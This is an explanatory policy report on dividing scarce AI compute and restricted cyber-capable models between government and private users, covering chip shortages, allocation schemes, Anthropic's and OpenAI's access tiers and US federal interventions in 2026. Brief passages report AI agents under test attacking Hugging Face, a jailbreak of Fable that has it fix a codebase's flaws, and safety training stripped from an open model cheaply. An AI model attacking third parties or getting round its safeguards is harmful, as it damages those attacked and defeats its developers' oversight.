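# Tiered access to scarce AI compute and model weights for government and commercial users

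## What is scarce, who holds it, and four ways to divide it

Tiered access means that whoever controls a scarce good serves different classes of user on different terms. In artificial intelligence, the good is computing power or a trained model. This report distinguishes official users (government bodies such as intelligence agencies, the military, civilian departments and national laboratories) from private users (companies and other non-government organisations). Someone has to choose between them when there are too few chips for everyone who wants them, or when a developer or a government judges a model too dangerous for general release.

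People arguing about access often conflate three goods: compute, model weights and use of a hosted model. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, along with their data centres and power. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and customers usually rent them by the hour. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Customers of a hosted model send requests over a network to a model that someone else runs, and never see the weights.

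Chip time is what economists call rival, because an hour that one party uses is unavailable to everyone else. Model weights can be copied at almost no cost without taking anything from the first holder, so they are scarce only because people restrict them, through secrecy (the developer keeps the file on guarded servers) and law (a contract, licence or export rule forbids passing it on). Hosted use is limited in both ways. Each request takes up chip time, so one customer can crowd out another, and the host can also refuse a customer, slow the service down or cut it off at short notice.

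Disputes over access can concern different goods. The chip shortage at US intelligence agencies is about compute, while the 2026 dispute over who could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was about hosted use. An agency without the chips to run a model would gain little from a copy of its weights.

A few countries and companies hold most of these resources. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a think-tank essay from 2025, put the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95%, and estimated that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes chips for both Nvidia and Google, had about 90% of leading-edge logic production. Buyers are concentrated too. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6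 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

Developers hold the weights of their strongest models but often don't own the chips they use. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic leases more than 300 megawatts of computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceX in a deal worth up to $45 billion over the coming years, even though Musk's companies also build rival models. Rules for Anthropic and rules for SpaceX would therefore cover different parts of the same service.

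### How short compute is

For most of 2026 compute was plainly scarce. Rents rose even on old chips, which is better evidence of a shortage than high prices for new ones, because chips normally lose value as they age. By October, the hourly cost of an Nvidia H100, a chip from the older Hopper generation, on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Hindustan Times. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives figures from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that show increases since January of 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the newer B200. Customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress said in November, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia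 sells the chips and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor, so neither is neutral, but contract terms also suggest a shortage. Cloud providers that once rented clusters without long commitments now want multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% upfront. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised its minimum term for smaller customers from one year to three, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*.

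Users of hosted models experienced the shortage mostly as worse service. According to the consultancy BCG, developers selling flat-rate subscriptions responded to tight capacity by setting rate limits, letting queues grow or throttling users rather than raising prices, and only later moved business customers to metered pricing. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) gives the uptime of Anthropic's programming interface as 98.95% over the 90 days to April 8, compared with the 99.99% that established cloud providers usually maintain. Over 90 days, those rates amount to nearly 23 hours and about 13 minutes of downtime, respectively. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free chips for coding and business products. Developers were therefore already dividing scarce compute among their customers and their own projects before any official tiers existed.

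The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though it had been $4.55 a year earlier, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Ronit Jain, whose startup compiles the index, attributes the drop to a new US export rule that left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese firms, although he also said that prices had begun to slip in October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays that report, adds that 59% of participants at one event for trading GPU contracts wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, and that an unnamed executive had seen multiyear rents on some of the most advanced chips fall by 30 to 40%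 within weeks.

It is unclear how much to read into this. NOWnews notes that most compute is provided under private long-term contracts that no index captures, and spot prices had already rebounded slightly by the end of the month. The late-November B300 price was still 58% above its level a year before, which looks more like an easing shortage than a glut. But rents can swing sharply. BCG puts the H100 at around $8 an hour in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 by April 2026. A rule for sharing out scarce compute will probably still be in force in some years when compute is not scarce.

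### Why supply responds slowly

Chip plants take years to build and equip. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC told investors on its October earnings call that demand still exceeded supply, after checking its customers' finances, data-centre construction and power, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Chipmaking equipment is also in short supply. TSMC announced an extra plant for its 3-nanometre process on the same call, but 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, puts volume production there in the first half of 2028, at least fourteen months after the call.

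Memory is the next constraint, because AI processors cannot work without it. The research firm TrendForce expects supplies to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, and large buyers have been reserving the available supply. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly through multiyear memory contracts, Tom's Hardware reports. Smaller cloud companies and startups have less bargaining power and may pay more.

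The chips also need a building and electricity. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, lists power availability and grid constraints alongside memory and chip manufacturing in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). In October, Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because computing capacity from outside providers would arrive late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* suggests electricity shortages and local opposition to data centres as possible causes, but Microsoft mentioned only contract delays.

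Total capacity is therefore close to fixed over a few weeks or months, which is how long most emergencies last. Any capacity that official users gain in that time comes from private users, unless some was idle.

### Four ways to divide a thousand units

Suppose capacity is 1,000 units and private users always want 900. Official users want 200 in normal times and 600 in a crisis. Total demand therefore exceeds capacity by 100 units in normal times and by 500 in a crisis. These numbers are illustrative.

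Priority means serving one class of user first and giving the other what is left. If official users come first, they take 200 units and leave 800, then take 600 in the crisis and leave 400. No compute sits idle, but private users bear the full change in official demand and lose half of their compute at a time they cannot predict.

A quota is a fixed share of shared capacity for one class of user. Suppose official users have a quota of 300 units and private users have the other 700. In normal times, official users need only 200 units. If users can't lend unused units, 100 sit idle while private demand goes unmet. In the crisis, official users need 600 units but get only 300, while private users keep their 700. If official users can lend their idle units, private users get 800 in normal times. The crisis split stays at 300 and 700, provided that the borrowers return the 100 units promptly.

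A dedicated stock is a set of chips, or copies of weights, that one class of user holds separately and controls. A stock of 300 units produces the same quantities as the quota without lending, including the 100 idle units. But the government can put the chips in its own building, cut them off from outside networks and admit only cleared staff. This makes the stock suitable for secret work, which a share of a commercial cluster may not be. The same isolation makes the idle units hard to lend.

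A standby right is a contract that lets official users take over commercial capacity when the government declares a defined emergency. Official users normally hold 200 units under ordinary contracts, and commercial users hold 800. Official users also pay a fee for a claim on 400 of the commercial units. When an emergency is declared, the split stays at 200 to 800 until the provider has moved commercial customers off the claimed units, and then becomes 600 to 400.

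| Arrangement | Normal times (official / private / idle) | Crisis (official / private) | Official shortfall in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 200 / 800 / 0 | 600 / 400 | 0 |
| Quota of 300, no lending | 200 / 700 / 100 | 300 / 700 | 300 |
| Quota of 300, with lending | 200 / 800 / 0 | 300 / 700 | 300 |
| Dedicated stock of 300 | 200 / 700 / 100 | 300 / 700 | 300 |
| Standby right over 400 | 200 / 800 / 0 | 200 / 800, then 600 / 400 after a delay | 400, then 0 |

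A dedicated stock and a standby right are both forms of reserve, meaning capacity that someone secures before needing it. Which serves official users better depends on how long the standby capacity takes to hand over. The stock leaves them 300 units short on every day of the crisis, while the standby right leaves them 400 short until the handover and not short at all afterwards. The standby right therefore gives the smaller total shortfall, measured in unit-days, as long as the handover takes less than three-quarters of the crisis. A one-week handover is tolerable in a month-long emergency, but it comes too late in a three-day cyberattack, when the stock would deliver 300 units from the first hour.

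The arithmetic applies to chips and to hosted use, where priority means a place at the front of the queue and a quota means a guaranteed volume of requests. It does not apply to weights, because giving an agency a copy takes none from anyone else. With nothing to queue for or share out, only the dedicated stock, of the four methods, applies to weights, since an agency either has its own copy or does not. The agency still needs chips to run the model, and those must come from one of the allocations in the table.

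### Runs and leakage

Runs and leakage can upset any of these splits. A run is a rush to acquire a scarce good because holders expect to lose access or expect the price to rise. Leakage is the movement of the good, or its capabilities, from the tier allowed to have it to users who are not.

Some companies are already signing for more capacity than they need as a hedge, Hindustan Times reports, even without an official tier to prompt them. BCG puts data-centre vacancy at 1% and says that customers have committed to roughly 92% of new capacity before it is built. Yet it also cites a finding that some of the GPU clusters businesses rent or own run at as little as 5% of capacity, though it thinks the leading developers use theirs much more fully. Part of the measured shortage still consists of chips that companies are holding just in case, and the sellers who appeared in November included AI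 companies trying to pass on leases they had signed.

A priority rule would give private users another reason to look for capacity outside the rule's reach, perhaps abroad. A private user who expects to drop from 800 units to 400 in a crisis gains little by signing for more of the same 1,000, since the rule covers those too. A quota gives private users less reason to look elsewhere, because their 700 units are safe.

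Fear of a cutoff date can start a rush to download model weights, but fear of a shortage cannot, because copying weights does not use them up. If a government announces that it will restrict a model whose weights people can still download, everyone with a use for the model has reason to take a copy first, and the later rule cannot undo that. If the developer has never released the weights, people cannot download them, though customers may rush to sign up for the hosted version.

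Chips leak when users in the closed tier will pay suppliers enough to outweigh the risk. Suppliers can smuggle the chips to these users or rent them time on chips held elsewhere. Chinese AI firms that could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips rented time on them in South-East Asian data centres, until the United States moved to close that route in November (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). A lendable quota has a similar weakness if borrowers can resell what they borrow.

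Weights leak when someone steals them, an insider copies them, or an authorised holder passes them on. The owner still has the original and may not notice. Hosted use leaks through shared accounts, resold access, and distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first model's answers and so reproduces some of its ability without obtaining its weights. A hundred smuggled chips give the closed tier only a hundred chips' worth of computing, whereas one leaked copy of the weights is enough for everyone who has the chips to run it.

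## Developers' own access tiers: Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some customers stronger cybersecurity tools than others, more because of the risk of misuse than because of any shortage of chips. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser helps the browser's maker fix it, but also helps an attacker exploit it. Both companies therefore sort users by who they are and what work they do. Both programmes give users access to hosted models without releasing the weights, so the developer can monitor approved users and cut them off.

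### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Eleven outside organisations joined at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Members could use Mythos to scan their own code and open-source code, and to run penetration tests (simulated attacks). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the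 model and $125 per million it produced. Members agreed to share what they learned where possible, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

None of the named launch partners was a government body. Anthropic said only that it was discussing Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. But Axios reported, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, even though the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. The public list of partners was therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic had divided access between government and private users.

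In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their code could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

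On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider scheme with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users per organisation to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Anthropic reviews every application for this top tier with the US government, but it moved existing Glasswing members there without making them reapply for current models.

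Government red teams face slightly less paperwork than corporate ones. A company's in-house red team, which attacks its employer's systems to test them, must document the company's security programme, identify the team and give evidence of its skills. A government red team doesn't have to document a security programme. Yet in October Anthropic said that it would be more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them. A defence contractor may therefore find it harder to get access than a bank. Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access.

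Approval does not reserve computing capacity, so an approved defender can still run out of compute. Subscribers on Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans, for instance, can use at most half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and the public Fable models combined.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started two months earlier and admitted far more people. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot in which individuals could verify their identity to meet fewer refusals, while security teams could ask to join an invitation-only programme with more permissive models. By April, OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, for the highest tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was neither practical nor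 appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company said it preferred objective criteria and automated checks, although it still writes the criteria itself.

In August, OpenAI reorganised access under its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. Separate screening software may block a request, or the model itself may refuse it. Daybreak Blue removed the screening for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, but left the model's own refusals in place. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

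OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test using advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue access therefore made almost no difference to advanced offensive work, although it may help a good deal with everyday defence, which this test did not cover. The Cyber model's advantage came more from refusing fewer requests than from greater skill. It beat Sol in one test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse in the standard version of a harder exploit test and in a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

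According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, individuals must have a paid plan, turn on extra account security and register a physical security key before they can start identity verification. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the verification includes a check of government identity documents. Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. For companies, an administrator applies, and OpenAI may ask about the company's security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. Governments have their own application route. In *Request Daybreak Access*, a form for organisations, OpenAI asks whether the applicant is a government entity or directly supports one. OpenAI so records official status, but it has not published a separate tier for official users.

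### Who gets the full GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions first and that Blue members would follow.

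Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the initial testers included both the US government and private companies in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

The general release began two days later with Daybreak organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version reviews code for security problems and patches them, but refuses requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw is real (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). Security teams often need such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first.

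By the end of November, most Blue members were still waiting for the less restricted Astra. The table shows the rules on OpenAI's Daybreak help page at that time.

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
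| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI says it is working to bring the less restricted Astra to all Blue members, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval in every case. Even if access to any one model widens over time, defenders in the lower tier can still lack the newest one as long as new models keep coming out.

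### The case for defenders first

The reasoning behind these programmes predates them. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed "differential access", which means shaping access to AI cyber capabilities to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Under this approach, access narrows as the risk of a capability rises.

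IAPS's least restrictive approach, Promote Access, is for lower-risk capabilities, which developers and governments should spread widely and encourage important defenders to adopt. Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities and combines controlled distribution with priority for certain defenders. Deny by Default is the strictest approach. Public Astra's code review resembles Promote Access, and Daybreak resembles Manage Access. Mythos in April was close to Deny by Default, with exceptions for chosen defenders.

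The argument is that if attackers will eventually get a similar model, defenders should use the time until then to find and fix flaws. A single patch from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation can also protect a great many people, including users who have never heard of Glasswing. This is a good reason to start with the makers of widely used software, even though they are already among the best-resourced defenders. By June, Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical.

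Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. Suppose a software maker learns of 1,000 flaws and can patch 100 a month. A six-month head start lets it fix 600. It would still fix only 600 if a stronger model found 2,000, unless that model also sped up patching. Many Glasswing members were using Mythos to write patches, but people still had to review and distribute them.

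### Tiers that follow the model

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a different approach that starts from the AI system and its risks and sorts systems into three tiers. AI for Learning covers deliberately limited systems that anyone can use anonymously, often with open weights. AI for Exploration is for research and development, and requires registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Full-Scale Frontier AI is for vetted organisations and purposes, and its use is logged and its weights are not public.

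Toh and Jain assign the tier based on a system's capability, how autonomously it acts, the potential consequences in its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system is placed in the highest tier that any of these four factors indicates. A moderately capable research model could therefore be placed in the top tier because it can operate for long periods without supervision. Labelling a powerful system "educational" would not lower its tier.

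Top-tier weights stay private because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy. In earlier work, researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter open model for less than $200 of compute, so a safety test of the original model reveals little about altered copies.

Access to a system in the frontier tier would still depend on who the user is, because someone must decide which organisations are fit to use it. Toh and Jain would judge them by legitimate need, responsibility, safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but these criteria do not settle whether a ministry, a bank or a volunteer software maintainer should come first. The scheme could also be stricter than OpenAI's current practice, because Astra's capability would probably put it in the frontier tier and ordinary ChatGPT subscribers are not vetted organisations. A regulator could allow the public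 version only by deciding that its refusals make it a separate, less capable system.

### Choosing customers

The companies choose their own customers, and those choices affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that success in the security industry now depends on access to models as well as on talent and data. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were all Glasswing launch partners, and OpenAI also lets them build its cyber models into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Rivals without access have to compete with weaker tools. Applicants who fail OpenAI's verification have limited recourse, because its support staff can neither override the result nor explain the checks behind it.

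Developers may also make poor access decisions because they cannot see the whole threat. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that the US government knows more about threats because it has classified intelligence, and that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators appeared less involved in the developers' programmes. Anthropic's June expansion partly addressed the concern about infrastructure. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the administration should decide who gets full-strength cyber tools and provide for emergency enrolment after a major incident. Emergency enrolment would help because Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications in two weeks and high demand has slowed the reviews, so a new applicant could easily wait through an entire cyberattack.

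Toh and Jain would put regulators, such as national AI safety institutes, in charge of the tiers. This would separate the choice of users from the developer's commercial interests, but it would also give a government power over which tools its own critics and contractors can use. Anthropic runs its own top tier but already consults the US government on every applicant.

### Small defenders

Glasswing had roughly 200 members after the June expansion. When it announced the expansion, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Jaya Baloo, chief information security officer at Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. The researchers who coined the term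 "differential access" support the approach, but they write in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into better defence at the organisations that need it most; a small hospital with no security team, for example, cannot do much with a list of 500 flaws.

Anthropic's most promising answer is to give people the model's results without letting them operate it. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests patches but does not let them ask Mythos for an exploit. Other security companies are building Mythos into their own products in the same way. The hospital could then get protection from a supplier without passing a background check, although it would have to pay for that protection and depend on the supplier. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities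 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

Toh and Jain's scheme is less useful here. Small users face the same attackers as large ones, but the scheme gives them broad access only to weaker systems and restricts the frontier tier to vetted organisations.

### How long the lead lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September, five months after Glasswing began. This suggests that a lead lasts months rather than years, although the companies use different tests, so it does not prove that the models are equal.

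Restrictions can also push defenders towards a rival's model. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked its requests, so it turned to an open Chinese model instead. That model was good enough for at least some of the work and was available to anyone, including attackers.

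Differential access can survive this objection because its proponents expect attackers to catch up, but slow approvals use up the lead that the programme is supposed to exploit. The objection is more serious for capability-based tiers, which are meant to be permanent. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical protocols. But companies follow those protocols because their products must work together, whereas a developer can publish frontier weights without anyone else's cooperation.

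### Leakage from the closed tier

Both companies try to prevent approved users from passing on their access. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members to resell access or use it to serve outside customers, and handles customer-facing work through a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work, and its two higher tiers also require background checks and devices controlled by the organisation. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Both companies normally keep usage records to check for abuse, although some customers are exempt.

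These controls are imperfect. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview around the time of its launch. OpenAI corrected a fault in its identity verification, then removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form for organisations that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

People can also obtain restricted capabilities without entering the closed tier. OpenAI applies different safeguards to the same Astra model, so a user who gets around the public version's refusals may obtain some of the capabilities available to Red members. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also screens requests and monitors accounts, so the remaining 8.5% is not an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed. But attackers can keep trying,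 and foreign firms can also use distillation to copy what a hosted model can do.

Hosting limits the damage from such leaks because Anthropic or OpenAI can close a stolen account, whereas neither could stop an intruder from using a stolen copy of the weights. After the account is closed, the intruder still knows about any vulnerabilities they have already found.

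## The federal government's say over who may use the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI drew up their own lists of trusted users, but from April 2026 federal officials increasingly helped decide who was on them. Officials first objected to an expansion of Project Glasswing. By the end of June they had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and were approving OpenAI's customers for a third model. Congress had written no law for this, so officials relied on requests, voluntary agreements and export controls.

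### The objection to 70 more organisations

In late April, about three weeks after launching Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic proposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, which would have raised the total from roughly 50 to 120. The White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried that wider access would increase the risk of misuse. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government, whose users already included the NSA.

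The security worry had some basis, since unauthorised users had already got into Mythos once. Every new member adds accounts that an intruder could steal or an employee could share.

The evidence for the compute worry is weaker. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* both repeat one Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials reportedly believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. A company spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that Anthropic was discussing the additional members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic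 problem*.

Demand from official users was growing too. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that agencies had been asking the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. The Departments of Energy and the Treasury, for example, could use it to look for weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system, which they help to protect. The White House was opposing new private users but preparing to add official ones. It was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Axios reported separately.

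### What the compute objection assumes

Suppose that Anthropic had a fixed amount of capacity for Mythos and that every organisation used the same amount. Increasing the number of organisations from 50 to 120 would reduce each one's share from 2% to about 0.83%, a fall of 58%. Anthropic would need 2.4 times as much capacity to give the original members as much as they had before.

The number of members is a poor measure of demand, because a company that scans its code once a month uses far less than an agency that runs the model all day. Capacity for Mythos was also not strictly fixed. Anthropic could have moved chips to it from its other models, though this would have left less capacity for the customers using those models.

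Even if both assumptions held, Anthropic could have protected official users by serving them first. Suppose that five of the original 50 members were government bodies and that each kept its 2%. They would take 10% of the capacity, leaving the other 115 members about 0.78% each, compared with 0.83% without priority. Protecting the five official users would therefore reduce each private user's share by only about 6%. The original private members would still lose more than half of their old share, but almost entirely because of the newcomers.

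The compute objection was therefore a better argument for giving official users priority, or a guaranteed volume of requests, than for turning 70 organisations away. Only the security objection required excluding them.

Reports of the dispute don't give figures for Anthropic's capacity or how much of it Mythos used. Downtime in Anthropic's API early in the year suggests that the company was short of compute in general. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was considering a new funding round at the time, partly to pay for the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. On the other hand, 70 more organisations is a small addition for a company with millions of users. Anthropic also knew its own capacity better than officials did, but it had a commercial reason to play down any shortage.

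The dispute ended without a public explanation. On June 2, Anthropic announced that it would expand access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Five weeks earlier, the White House had opposed an expansion less than half that size. With the same capacity and equal use, each original member's share would have fallen by 75%. It is unclear whether Anthropic had gained capacity or the White House had changed its mind. This was the year's only dispute over hosted models in which officials reportedly cited a shortage of compute, as later federal restrictions were based on security.

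### Early testing and the June order

Meanwhile, the government was arranging to examine models before their release. On May 5, the administration announced agreements between several developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. The accounting firm EY notes that the agreements were voluntary. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that the three companies would give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or disabled safeguards. Testers need these versions because when a model refuses a dangerous request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. The reported terms did not give CAISI a say in who could use the models afterwards.

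Trump went further in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2. He had called off a signing in late May, saying he disliked parts of the order and feared it would weaken the United States in competition with China. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft would have given the government access for 90 days, but the final version cut this to at most 30.

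*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer could also work with the government to choose those partners for early access.

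Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Many news reports instead describe the period as a review before public release. Official users would get a head start on everyone else, but no guaranteed share of capacity once other users arrived. The order leaves open whether agencies could use a model for their work during the 30 days or only test it. It also mentions restrictions on use without defining them.

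Parts of the order were meant to widen access. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the sort of small defenders that the developers' own programmes had largely missed. But as Mondaq points out, the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

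The section on frontier models ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. The statement applies only to that section and does not limit powers the government has under other laws.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws to direct Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models only days earlier. Fable 5 was meant for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 was the more powerful cybersecurity model.

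The directive rested on export controls. US export rules cover shipments abroad and also "deemed exports", in which someone gives a foreign national inside the country access to controlled technology. The ban on foreign access therefore applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, so Americans lost access too. The company had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people and presumably could not check all their nationalities at short notice.

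Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

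Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics also wrote to the administration to express concern. The government may have had evidence it did not share, but the case for recalling Fable looks weak based on what became public.

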